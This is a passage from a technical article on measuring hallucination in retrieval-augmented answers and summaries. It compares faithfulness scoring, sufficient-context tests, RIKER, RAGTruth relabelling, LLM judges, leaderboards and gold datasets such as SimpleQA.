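The "30 days" answer showed that an answer can be faithful to the retrieved documents and still be false. When the documents are outdated, a model that follows them more closely will repeat their mistakes more often. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024) separates faithfulness from correctness for this reason.

The documents may also lack the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found this in 55.4% of the examples it used from Musique, a benchmark whose questions require two to four linked facts. Ideally, a model would abstain in these cases, but adding documents made models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%.

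Across the datasets, leading models still correctly answered 35–62% of the questions for which the documents were insufficient. Some of these answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and others combined the documents with the model's own knowledge. For example, one question asked which role a film's star had played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*, and the documents named the film's actresses but not their sitcom roles. A model that learned the role in training can answer correctly, but a strict faithfulness scorer should mark the answer as unsupported.

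When retrieved documents conflict, the result depends on how the scorer combines them. Suppose the search step returns both the old handbook, which gives a refund period of 30 days, and a newer web page, which says 14. A scorer that uses whichever document best supports a claim will pass both answers. The first stage of RT4CHART, Yu and colleagues' scorer, instead divides the documents into overlapping windows, compares each claim with every window, and lets any contradiction outweigh any support. If the two refund periods fall in different windows, both answers fail.

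A second stage rereads all the documents together and can reverse that verdict. Yu and colleagues report, however, that their scorer still sometimes flags faithful answers when documents conflict. Neither way of combining the documents establishes which refund period is in force. The system needs dates or version numbers to determine that, and a policy for using them when documents conflict.

### One hundred claims

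Suppose the shop takes 100 claims from its assistant's answers and has a person check each one twice, once against the retrieved documents and once against the rules in force.

| | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by the documents | 80 | 6 | 86 |
| Unsupported | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| Total | 89 | 11 | 100 |

Faithfulness is 86%, factual accuracy is 89%, and 5% of claims are neither supported nor true. The first two figures are close only because the 6 false claims that are supported nearly offset the 9 true claims that are not.

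Faithfulness is much worse at identifying *which* claims are false. A perfect faithfulness scorer would flag the 14 unsupported claims, but only 5 of those are false, and it would miss the other 6 false claims. Its balanced accuracy against the truth would be (5/11 + 80/89) / 2, or 68%. A better judge can't fix this, because the scorer already identifies every unsupported claim correctly.

The three groups of problem claims call for different fixes:

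| Claims | Likely fault | Who should look first |
|---|---|---|
| 6 supported but false | A document is wrong or outdated | Whoever maintains the documents |
| 9 unsupported but true | The search missed a document, or the model used its own knowledge | Whoever runs the search step |
| 5 neither | The model invented or misread something | Whoever chooses the model and writes the prompt |

These are only starting points. If the collection already contains the corrected refund policy, the 6 false claims are partly a search problem, because the system retrieved the old version. If no document covers the 9 true claims, someone may need to write one. If the retrieved documents didn't answer the questions behind the last 5 claims, the assistant should have abstained, but a better search might also have prevented the errors.

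LatticeFlow, a company that sells AI evaluation software, has a metric called *RAG Hallucination* that counts only the last group as hallucination. LatticeFlow calls the 9 true claims "self-knowledge" and treats the 6 false ones as a separate problem, "noise sensitivity". The assistant's hallucination score would therefore be 0.05.

That figure can't be calculated from the two headline percentages. With faithfulness at 86% and accuracy at 89%, anywhere from 0% to 11% of claims could be neither faithful nor accurate, so each claim needs both labels. LatticeFlow first checks claims against the documents and then compares the unsupported ones with a verified answer. When the verified answer is short, this can label true claims as hallucinations. If the answer is only "14 days", for example, a true but unsupported remark about opening hours counts as a hallucination. The procedure also never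 checks supported claims against the verified answer, so it can't find the 6 that are false.

### Scoring the search step

One partial remedy is to score retrieval and generation separately. Traditional retrieval metrics measure how many of the top results are relevant, or how many of the relevant documents appear among them, but people have to label the relevant documents first. RAGAS avoids this labeling by having a model extract the retrieved sentences that could help answer the question. The context relevance score is the number of extracted sentences divided by the total number retrieved. If the question is about refunds and the search returns a 20-sentence handbook page with one sentence about them, the score is 5%.

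A low score helps identify padding, which costs money and can distract the model, but an outdated sentence scores the same as a current one. The measure was also less reliable than faithfulness. It matched human preferences 70% of the time, and Es and colleagues found that ChatGPT often struggled to pick out the crucial sentences, especially in long contexts.

Joren and colleagues instead test whether the documents contain enough information for a definitive answer. They define context as sufficient if there is some plausible answer to the question given the information in that context. The evaluator doesn't need to know the answer in advance. For example, "Bob's mother was born in New York" is insufficient for a question about Bob's birthplace. The context becomes sufficient if the documents add that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Inconclusive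 or contradictory documents count as insufficient.

Gemini 1.5 Pro applied this definition with 93% accuracy on 115 difficult examples that people had labelled, making about eight mistakes. Because the set is so small, the true error rate could be noticeably higher or lower. Accuracy fell to 87% without a worked example in the prompt.

Making the system abstain whenever the documents are insufficient would discard many correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead fed the sufficiency label and the model's own confidence estimate into a logistic regression that predicted which answers were hallucinated, and the system abstained on the riskiest ones. For Gemini, GPT and Gemma models, correct answers made up a 2–10% larger share of those the system gave than when it used confidence alone. The benefit varied by model and dataset, and Gemma 27B gained nothing on Musique.

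A sufficiency test can help diagnose the 5 claims that are neither supported nor true. If the documents contained the answer, the model failed to use it. If they didn't, the search or the abstention rule may need fixing. The test won't find the 6 supported falsehoods, because documents count as sufficient by design even when the answer they contain is wrong, as with the old handbook's "30 days".

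### Keeping some verified answers

To find those 6 claims, the shop needs evidence from outside its retrieved documents. It can run the questions in a gold dataset through the same system, log the documents retrieved for each question, and give every claim both labels. The shop can still use the faithfulness score on live traffic, with the gold dataset results as a guide to how far to trust it.

In the example, 6 of the 86 supported claims (7%) are false. If the gold questions resemble real ones, about 7% of the supported claims in live answers should also be false. This estimate is rough. Even if the claims were independent, 6 errors in 86 would be compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 14%, and the real uncertainty is larger because claims from the same answer often share a source. The gold answers also need updating whenever the refund policy changes, or they will be as outdated as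 the handbook.

### Building documents from known facts

Another way to get verified answers is to invent the facts first. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, does this with a method called RIKER:

1. A program fills a database with invented people, properties, dates and amounts.
2. Templates turn the records into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations, with varied wording and layout. No language model writes any of the text.
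3. The program generates questions from the same database, so it already knows the answers.
4. It scores each reply against the database with fixed rules, so no judge is needed.

The same characters appear in different documents. A sales agent who closes a lease can also appear in a field report and a staff evaluation, so questions can draw on several documents. Roig can also generate a new collection whenever a model might have seen the old one in training.

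Some questions have no answer in the documents. They ask about a person who appears nowhere in the collection, or about the pet deposit in a lease that has no pet clause. The right reply is "Unknown" or "N/A", and any specific answer about the missing person must be an invention. Roig compared ten models on 150 questions of this kind and 150 about facts that do appear, with four separate sets of questions. Four of the models show the range:

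| Model | Correct when the fact exists | Invented an answer when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 96.7% | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 95.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 92.7% | 15.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86.3% | 38.8% |

GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 were almost equally good at finding facts, but DeepSeek-V3.1 invented answers eight times as often. A test set in which every question has an answer would not have shown that difference.

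The results were fairly stable for strong models. The overall accuracy of GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 varied by 1.5 percentage points across four independently generated collections. The accuracy of Granite-4-Small, the weakest of the four models tested, varied by 6.1 points.

The main experiment covered 33 models and, with the extra checks, processed more than 21 billion tokens (word fragments). Some of its results for short contexts rest on very few questions. At 32,000 tokens, GLM-4.5's invention rate of 0% is based on only about 11 of the 110 questions, each asked eight times, because the rest didn't test whether models invent answers. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, repeated the work with more questions, 35 open-weight models and 172 billion tokens. In that study, GLM-4.5 invented answers to 1.6–1.9% of the unanswerable questions at 32,000 tokens,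 with randomness in its output switched off.

In the larger study, the lowest rate was 1.19% at 32,000 tokens. It nearly tripled at 128,000 tokens, and every model tested at 200,000 exceeded 10%. Setting the "temperature" to zero, which is commonly advised to switch off randomness, gave the best overall accuracy in about 60% of cases, but most models invented fewer answers at higher temperatures. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are poor estimates for current systems, but the increase with length still suggests testing a RAG system with as much text as it will receive in use.

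A more basic limitation of RIKER is that every document in both studies matches the database, so a claim the documents support can't be false. Roig also put the whole collection into the prompt, so these experiments didn't test search. He suggests adding deliberate contradictions in future versions. For example, a developer could generate an expired lease and its replacement, record in the database which one is in force, and count how often the system uses the old one.

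Invented documents are still tidier than real ones. Roig describes success on RIKER as necessary but not sufficient, because a system that can't extract known facts from clean documents is unlikely to manage with messy ones, but a system that passes the test may still fail on real documents.

### RAGTruth and its successors

Many of the published accuracy figures for RAG scorers are based on one collection of human labels, *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024). It contains 17,790 responses from six models to 2,965 inputs. The models answered everyday questions from web passages, summarised news, and described businesses from structured data and reviews. Two people independently marked the hallucinated spans in each response, and a third reviewed large disagreements. The first two agreed on 91.8% of responses but only 78.8% of spans.

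They sorted the spans by whether each one contradicted the source or added baseless information, and by whether the error was evident or subtle. In one evident contradiction, the source gave weeks 24 to 30 of pregnancy as the best time for 3D ultrasound pictures, but the model's response gave weeks 20 to 32. Overall, 43.1% of responses contained a hallucination. The rate was 29.1% for question answering and 68.6% for business descriptions.

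Because of that gap between tasks, a detector can score above chance on the benchmark without comparing any answer with its source. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) warns that features of the tasks may correlate with the hallucination labels. Based on the published counts, a detector that flagged every business description and passed everything else would catch 56% of the hallucinated responses and pass 81% of the sound ones, giving it a balanced accuracy of 68%.

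The labels are also incomplete. RAGTruth++, a 2025 revision by the company Blue Guardrails, covers 408 of the responses and raises the number of spans labeled as hallucinated in them from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues then revised the labels for 2,675 test responses. A language model flagged 1,546 responses where its labels differed from the original ones, and two of the researchers reviewed each one. They found hallucinations in 676 responses that the original annotators had marked as clean, which raised the number of hallucinated responses to 1.68 times the original count.

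Some of the missed errors are clear, such as when a source said an illness affected 100 people (95 passengers and 5 crew) and the model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew". Others depend on how strict the reader is, including the largest group, generalisations that go beyond the source, which make up 39% of the new spans. Yu and colleagues also tested their own detector on these labels, and its design follows the same strict standard as their review. Part of the increase therefore probably reflects a stricter standard, but the passenger example and the result from Blue Guardrails suggest that the original annotators missed many errors.

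The figures from Yu and colleagues imply that about 40% of the responses originally marked clean contained at least one error under the new labels. In the comparison described earlier, the judge gpt-6-sol flagged 28.8% of the RAGTruth responses labelled sound, and some of those flags may have been correct. Its tie with the more lenient pplx might not hold if the responses were relabelled.

Detectors trained on the original labels may have learned to overlook the same errors. *LettuceDetect* (2025) trained a small model on RAGTruth to mark hallucinated words. On the 2,675 revised responses, the model caught only 55% of the hallucinated ones, though 91% of its flags were correct. RT4CHART, which uses GPT-4o mini and needs no training examples, caught 92%, and 78% of its flags were correct. It cost about one cent per answer.

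Researchers still relied on RAGTruth in 2026. *CORTEX* (2026) describes it as the only public RAG benchmark with human labels detailed enough to test detectors word by word. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses its question-answering responses, in which the hallucination rate ranges from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama-2-7B. The six models that produced RAGTruth's responses all date from 2023, so the human labels mostly show how well scorers detect older models' mistakes. *LEMON* (2026) adds responses from three newer models, but another language model labelled them, and a check of a sample found that the labelling model mainly erred by flagging too much.

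### Does faithfulness measure obedience?

In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) object to using faithfulness as a general measure of hallucination. They argue that it is closely tied to the ability to follow instructions, because the model must use only the supplied text when told to. A model that adds a true fact from memory may have disobeyed the prompt without making anything up. Their benchmark instead asks models to cite sources and checks the cited web pages.

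The example of the 100 claims supports the objection. Suppose the shop switches to a model that sticks more closely to the documents, leaving out the 9 true but unsupported claims and changing nothing else. Faithfulness rises from 86% to 86/91, or 95%, although the assistant still invents the same 5 claims and repeats the same 6 errors from the documents. Factual accuracy falls slightly, from 89% to 88%, and customers lose 9 correct claims.

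But a shop may reasonably want its assistant to stick to the retrieved documents. Niu and colleagues labelled unsupported statements as hallucinations even when they might be true, such as a claim that a restaurant accepts credit cards when the source doesn't mention payment. They reasoned that models often get detailed facts wrong, partly because their knowledge goes out of date, and that RAG applications usually instruct models not to state unsupported facts. If the refund assistant answers correctly from memory, the next policy change could make that answer wrong, and updating the handbook wouldn't necessarily fix it.

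The objection also doesn't apply to every faithfulness error. Giving the wrong weeks for an ultrasound is a misreading of the source, whether or not the prompt allowed outside knowledge. But additions were much more common than contradictions in RAGTruth, especially in question answering, so the objection could affect a large share of its labels.

Faithfulness is therefore a poor way to rank models by how often they invent facts in general, but a good way to check a system whose answers are supposed to follow its documents. If a research assistant is allowed to use its own knowledge, a claim that its documents don't support needs a factual check before it is counted as a hallucination. RIKER partly avoids this problem because its people and leases are invented, so a model can't know the answers from training.

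Niu and colleagues allowed for both uses by separately marking unsupported statements that may be true. A team that did the same with the 100 claims could report that 14% were unsupported and 5% were both unsupported and false.

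## What should a summary be checked against?

Summaries are simpler to check than RAG answers in one respect, because the source document is a complete reference for faithfulness. A summary's reader wants to know what that document says, and the model normally receives all of it, whereas a customer who asks about refunds wants to know the shop's actual rule, and the retrieved passages are only evidence about it.

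The source a summary is checked against has to be coherent. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) collected human labels for summaries and dropped passages that contradicted themselves or had advertisements and image captions mixed into the text. If readers rely on a summary for the truth, someone also needs to check that the article itself is accurate.

### Comparing with a human-written summary

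Many summarisation datasets come with a summary that a person wrote, and it is tempting to use that as the reference. Suppose a library puts up this notice:

> The library will close for repairs from 3 May to 20 June. Readers can return books to the town hall during the repairs. Fines will still build up.

A librarian summarises it as "The library will close for repairs from 3 May to 20 June". The word F1 formula given earlier then scores two other summaries against the librarian's:

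| Summary | Faithful to the notice? | Word F1 |
|---|---|---|
| "The library will close for repairs from 3 May to 30 June" | No | 0.92 |
| "Readers can return books to the town hall during the repairs" | Yes | 0.26 |

The second summary scores badly because it reports a different part of the notice. Any summary leaves out most of its source, so two faithful summaries of a long document may share few facts. Overlap with a human summary mainly shows whether the model chose the same facts and similar words. The human summary can also contain things the source lacks, like the year a journalist added to the article about London's mayoral race.

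Lamsiyah, Nourbakhsh and Schommer (2025) review more than 40 studies in *Trust but Verify* and report that ROUGE and BLEU, which both measure shared word sequences, correlate poorly with human judgements of faithfulness. BERTScore generally does better, but it is less reliable for summaries that heavily reword their source.

### When the addition is true

Whether a true addition, such as the year the library opened, should count as an error depends on what the summary is for.

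Bao and colleagues had people label such cases separately. They took summaries by ten models from Vectara's hallucination leaderboard, kept the passages on which popular detectors disagreed most, and had annotators mark every suspicious span with one of three labels:

- **Unwanted:** the span contradicts the passage, or adds something that is neither true nor inferable from the passage.
- **Benign:** the passage doesn't support the span, but world knowledge, common sense or logic does, so a reader would accept or even welcome it.
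- **Questionable:** whether it is a hallucination depends on whom you ask.

Each summary takes the worst label of any of its spans. The share of bad summaries then depends heavily on which labels count:

| Model | Unwanted | Unwanted or questionable | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3% | 52.5% | 65.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.3% | 54.1% | 62.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2% | 62.3% | 83.6% |
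| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.5% | 75.4% | 83.6% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet looks far better than Qwen2.5-7B if only unwanted spans count, and exactly as bad if benign ones count too. (All the rates are high because the passages were unusually difficult.)

Summaries of clinical notes are the clearest case for counting every claim the source doesn't support as a hallucination. *AgenticSum* (Piya and Beheshti, 2026) applies this rule to diagnoses, treatments and patient attributes that a model infers without explicit support in the record, however plausible they sound. Suppose a note lists the drug metformin and the summary adds that the patient has type 2 diabetes. That is a good guess, but doctors also prescribe metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome, and the next doctor would assume a colleague had recorded the diabetes diagnosis. Even if the guess were correct, the summary would misreport the note. The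 same applies to summaries of contracts, minutes and witness statements, which readers use as a record of what the source contains.

In a news digest, by contrast, most readers lose nothing if an article mentions a hospital in Belfast and the summary adds that Belfast is in the United Kingdom. But allowing true additions takes more work than the strict count, because someone has to verify them using something other than the source.

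People also disagree about borderline cases. Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.75 for the consistent and unwanted labels, but 0.58 when the annotators' questionable labels were a third category alongside "unwanted" and "consistent or benign". Both figures describe agreement after the annotators had discussed their differences. When they worked alone, alpha was sometimes as low as 0.

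### Judges tend to miss true additions

In practice, an LLM judge's own knowledge interferes when it applies the strict count, though in theory having the source should be enough.

Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, tested this with news summaries that mix the two kinds of error. They took correct summaries and added a short description from Wikidata, a public database of facts, to one of the names. For example, "Belfast, a city of the United Kingdom" is a true addition and "Belfast, a city in America" is a false one, but the source article supports neither. The resulting 1,336 summaries are split roughly evenly among those with a true addition, a false addition and no addition.

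The judge had to say which group each summary belonged to. GPT-4o's F1, averaged over the three groups, was 0.46, compared with 0.32 for random guessing. The best retrieval method raised GPT-4o's F1 to 0.50. In that method, the judge first checks a claim against the article, then works out what information is missing and looks it up in a knowledge base.

Additions that were true but not in the article were the main source of error. Qi and colleagues read 30 of the mistakes GPT-4o made when told to think step by step. In 19 of them, it had marked the summary as fully supported because it either relied on its own knowledge or treated the added fact as part of the article. Their best retrieval method corrected 11 of those 19. The inserted phrases all have the same grammatical form, and the false ones are random descriptions of something else, so the scores are a poor guide to a judge's accuracy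 on ordinary summaries. But judges probably confuse "true" with "in the source" on other datasets too, and that would matter a great deal to a hospital.

A stricter prompt can make a judge model pass fewer inaccurate responses. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared seven judge prompts on 402 human-labelled responses to requests about a supplied document. When GPT-4o gave one verdict on the whole response, it passed 94% of the inaccurate responses and failed 1% of the accurate ones. A strict prompt told it to label every sentence, quote the excerpt that fully supports it, and use no world knowledge unless it is "truly trivial". GPT-4o then passed 32% of the inaccurate responses and failed 17% of the accurate ones, and its balanced accuracy rose from about 53% to 75%. A milder version of the sentence-by-sentence prompt still passed 53% of the inaccurate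 responses, so much of the gain seems to come from telling the judge to be strict.

### Existing detectors on four datasets

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest comparison of scorers on summaries. It uses four sets of human labels: AggreFact, with summaries by pre-ChatGPT models; the summaries in RAGTruth; TofuEval, with summaries of meetings; and FaithBench, without the benign and questionable cases. It tests seven trained detectors and six language models as judges, both claim by claim and on whole summaries.

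These are some of the balanced accuracies. The judges used the RAGAS prompt for claims and the strict FACTS prompt for whole summaries.

| Scorer | Four-set average, by claim | Four-set average, whole summary | FaithBench, by claim | FaithBench, whole summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 67.1% | 65.8% | 66.7% | 52.6% |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 68.8% | 62.5% | 61.6% | 55.0% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 71.2% | 73.5% | 60.1% | 55.7% |
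| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 76.6% | 65.3% | 65.9% |
| o3-mini | 72.1% | 75.0% | 67.4% | 68.8% |

GPT-4o with a different whole-summary prompt had the highest average of any method, 77.4%. No method exceeded 68.8% on FaithBench, partly because Bao and colleagues looked for passages on which detectors disagreed. Those detectors included GPT-4o and HHEM, so the dataset is especially hard for those two.

In the MiniCheck tests, splitting single sentences into claims made little difference. The results for whole summaries are more mixed. On FaithBench, all seven trained detectors did better when checking summaries claim by claim, some by more than ten points. Averaged over the four datasets, four of the seven did better that way. GPT-4o and o3-mini had better averages when checking whole summaries, but the prompts also differed, so the difference may not be due to splitting alone. The FACTS prompt also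 tells the judge to label each sentence, so the judge still works through the summary in pieces while seeing the surrounding text. The results favour splitting summaries into claims for a small detector and, more tentatively, giving a strong judge the whole summary with instructions to go through it sentence by sentence.

### Showing the judge marked examples

Tamber and colleagues then gave the judge more help with a method called FaithJudge, which uses the ten human-labeled summaries of each FaithBench article. When the judge scores one summary, its prompt includes the article and the other nine summaries, along with the spans people marked in them, the labels and the matching passages in the source.

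With examples, balanced accuracy on FaithBench rose to 84.0% when o3-mini was the judge. GPT-4o reached 79.5%, while the small Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.8%, about the same as without examples. The examples presumably show a capable judge where models tend to make mistakes about an article. For instance, a summary might confuse two people who have the same job.

The detailed counts for o3-mini show what it still missed:

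| Human label | Summaries | Flagged by FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 396 | 322 (81%) |
| Questionable | 67 | 38 (57%) |
| Benign | 84 | 34 (40%) |
| Consistent | 203 | 27 (13%) |

The 84.0% comes from the first and last rows alone. If benign and questionable summaries count as errors, balanced accuracy falls to 77.6%. This judge also misses true additions, even when the prompt includes marked examples of them. That supports Qi and colleagues' finding with evidence from more natural text. An evaluator who knows these error rates can at least correct a reported hallucination rate for them.

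FaithJudge needs annotated summaries of the same article as the summary it is judging. This suits a leaderboard, where every new model summarises the same articles and the labels can be reused. A hospital that summarises new notes every day has no such labels, and annotating nine summaries of a note to check a tenth would take more work than checking the tenth by hand. The 84% is therefore not an estimate of how well a judge will do on new documents.

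### A panel of judges, and answers that say nothing

Jacovi and colleagues developed their prompts for FACTS Grounding, a benchmark of 1,719 requests about documents of up to 32,000 tokens. The requests are for summaries, answers or rewrites. Each request includes an instruction for the model to use only the document, and a response fails if it contains even one unsupported claim.

Three models act as judges, and the score is the average of their pass rates. The first version used Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Jacovi and colleagues used a panel because judges favour their own writing. In their tests, models rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average. A panel reduces the effect of this bias, but it isn't reliably more accurate than a single judge. Tamber and colleagues found that adding three weaker judges to o3-mini lowered FaithJudge's balanced accuracy on FaithBench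 from 84.0% to 80.2%, but a different panel of three beat o3-mini alone on RAGTruth's summaries.

The benchmark also rejects responses that are faithful but useless. Asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, a model could reply, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The financial report supports this reply, but the reply doesn't explain the fall. The judges therefore decide separately whether a response addresses the request, and the response counts as inaccurate if all three decide it doesn't. This lowered scores by 1–5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

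The filter is weak. The published error rates on 450 labelled responses imply that the individual judges missed between 63% and 81% of the inadequate ones. Since all three judges have to agree, the panel can catch at most about 19% of inadequate responses, the share caught by its least sensitive member. Jacovi and colleagues chose unanimity to keep the benchmark focused on grounding and remove only the worst responses.

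### Why the leaderboards disagree

Gemini 2.0 Flash had very different results on three leaderboards. The Vectara figure comes from Ecosyste.ms's copy of the August 2025 leaderboard, and the FACTS figure is for an experimental version of the model.

| Leaderboard | Texts | Scorer | Non-answers | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara, old version | About 1,000 articles, half of them under about 217 words | HHEM | Reported separately | 0.7% |
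| FaithJudge | 511 articles and RAG tasks | o3-mini with marked examples | Count as failures | 10.2% |
| FACTS Grounding, first version | 1,719 requests about documents | Three judges | Count as failures if the judges agree | 16.4% |

The choice of texts explains a good deal. FaithJudge takes its texts from FaithBench, which is difficult by design, and from the parts of RAGTruth where at least one earlier model had hallucinated. Vectara's old articles had become so easy that they no longer separated the leading models.

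The measured hallucination rate also depends on the judge. Tamber and colleagues had three judges score the same 511 responses by Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini 2.0 Flash itself flagged 31 responses as hallucinated (6%), o3-mini flagged 52 (10%) and Llama 4 Maverick flagged 71 (14%). But the judges ranked the three models they compared in nearly the same order, which suggests that rankings within one leaderboard are more trustworthy than the rates.

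Both of the older leaderboards changed in late 2025. Vectara's switched to more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, including legal, medical and technical texts. Its prompt forbids inference and the use of internal knowledge, and limits the summary to 20% of the original's length. Among models that answered at least 95% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 all exceeded 10%.

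*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the second version of FACTS Grounding, which keeps the requests but replaces the judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at 74.2%, compared with 83.6% for the leader on the first version. The new judges are probably stricter, since newer models are unlikely to have become that much worse at the task.

The new boards rank models differently too. Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0% on FACTS Grounding, virtually tied for second place among 15 models. On Vectara's board it hallucinated in 13.6% of summaries and missed the top 25. Vectara's prompt says "Do not infer", and models that reason at length may follow that instruction less reliably. Vectara's single detector may also be biased against the way these models write. The published figures can't distinguish between these explanations. A team choosing a model for discharge summaries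 would learn more by testing models on fifty of its own documents than from either ranking.

### Long sources

Vectara found higher hallucination rates on longer articles. Longer articles tend to get longer summaries, and response-level hallucination rates are biased against long outputs, which may explain part of the difference.

Lamsiyah and colleagues report that scorers based on entailment models or on questions and answers are also less reliable for long sources. Some newer methods find the few source sentences most relevant to each summary sentence and compare it only with those. This usually works for a date or a name, but it brings back the weakness of RAG, because the scorer compares the summary with retrieved passages instead of the whole document. If a report mentions four committee meetings in four chapters and the summary says that the committee met four times, a scorer that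 retrieves sentences from only two of those chapters will flag a correct statement.

Good labels are also harder to get. Experts disagreed even about the original FaithBench passages, half of which have between 106 and 380 words. For longer texts, Lamsiyah and colleagues point to guidelines under which people label a sample of clauses instead of whole summaries. This improves agreement and saves work.

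### What the summary leaves out

The summary "Readers can return books to the town hall during the repairs" is fully supported by the library's notice, but it leaves out the dates and the fines, so a reader who relies on it may end up owing money. Lamsiyah and colleagues define faithfulness so that omissions count against it, but nearly all the scorers described so far only check whether the source supports what the summary contains, so they cannot detect a missing fact. In the extreme case, which Tamber and colleagues acknowledge, a model could avoid hallucinations altogether by copying out part of the article.

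Some omissions make the remaining text inaccurate. If a study found that a drug lowered blood pressure in mice, and the summary drops "in mice", the remaining sentence claims more than the source supports, and a good scorer can flag it. But if the summary of a patient's record leaves out a penicillin allergy, every remaining sentence may still be accurate.

To catch this, the evaluator has to run the comparison in the other direction. Someone lists the facts that a summary of the document must contain, and the scorer checks whether the summary supports each one:

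$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{essential facts that the summary supports}}{\text{all essential facts}}.$$

If the library decides that the dates, the return point and the fines are all essential, the librarian's own summary has a coverage of 1/3.

Cheng and colleagues use this approach for questions about images. People list the essential facts for each question, and a response counts as accurate only if it covers most of them and contradicts none. GPT-5 avoided contradictions more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro (64.7% against 58.8%), but Gemini covered the essential facts more often (67.7% against 59.9%). GPT-5 would have ranked higher if only errors counted, but Gemini ranked higher on the combined score (46.9% against 44.1%). Automatic coverage scores agreed only moderately with human ones (rank correlation 0.64), so people need to check coverage too.

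Listing the essential facts takes the most work, and the list depends on who will read the summary. A pharmacist and a physiotherapist need different facts from the same discharge note. A hospital could have clinicians list the essential facts for a sample of notes. It could also check every summary for allergies and current drugs, since the record often stores those as separate fields.

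## When are verified answers the right reference?

When a model answers a factual question from memory, the scorer has no source document to check it against, as it would for a summary, so it needs an answer that someone has already verified. A gold dataset supplies one for each of its questions. It works best for questions with one short answer that people agree on and that won't change, which excludes much of what users ask.

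The choice of questions determines which failures a gold dataset can find. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) has 817 questions that some people would get wrong because of a common misconception, on subjects such as health, law and finance. The best model tested answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models generally did worst. That makes sense if models pick up popular falsehoods from the text they learn to imitate, but these results are little guide to how models handle obscure facts. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) also reports that TruthfulQA has become so easy that it no longer separates the leading models.

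### Building and grading a gold dataset

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, tests obscure facts instead. One of its 4,326 questions asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, describe how they built it:

1. An annotator writes a question with a single, lasting answer and links to a web page that supports it. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" fails, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are both right. "Which city" fixes the problem.
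2. The annotator reads answers from four OpenAI models and keeps the question only if at least one is wrong.
3. A second annotator answers the question without seeing the first answer. The question goes if the two answers differ, or if the second annotator thinks the answer is disputable or could change.
4. The remaining questions need sources from at least two different websites.

Wei and colleagues then had a third person answer 1,000 of the finished questions. After excluding errors made by that person and by the automatic grader, they found faults in 2.8% of the questions. One asked what year an exhibition showed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, but there were two such years.

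The second step makes the dataset deliberately hard, so GPT-4o's 61% error rate on these questions doesn't measure how often it is wrong in ordinary use.

A language model grades each reply by comparing it with the verified answer. For a question about which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, the grades look like this:

| Reply | Grade |
|---|---|
| "Wout Weghorst" | Correct |
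| "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" | Incorrect |
| "I don't know the answer to that question" | Not attempted |

Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with the grader on only two. The judges in the previous sections did far worse, but they had to find support for a claim somewhere in a document, whereas this grader only has to decide whether two short answers match.

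Even so, Haas and colleagues found many problems in SimpleQA. It had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, probably because annotators had found an easy way to produce acceptable questions. Haas and colleagues removed near-duplicates, corrected or dropped questions whose sources disagreed, and balanced the topics. They also removed 809 questions because the websites behind them had restricted how AI companies may use their pages. The cleaned version has 1,000 questions.

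The grading also changed. For a question about the number of UN Volunteers in 2019, the old answer key listed 8,282, and a reply of 8,333 failed. The new key accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. A reply that lists several guesses without choosing one now counts as not attempted, so a model can't gain by listing every possibility.

Cleaning a test by removing bad questions makes it easier, so Haas and colleagues favoured questions that three leading models had answered wrongly. GPT-4o, one of the three, scored 3.5 points lower on the cleaned set, probably partly because of this selection.

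### Which "hallucination rate"?

Because each response is graded as right, wrong or an abstention, the same results can produce several hallucination rates. For example, suppose two models are each asked 100 questions. Model A gets 50 right and 50 wrong, while Model B gets 40 right and 10 wrong and abstains on the other 50.

| Wrong answers as a share of | Model A | Model B | What the rate describes |
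|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 50% | 10% | How often someone who asks gets a false answer |
| Attempted questions | 50% | 20% | How often an answer is false, once the model gives one |
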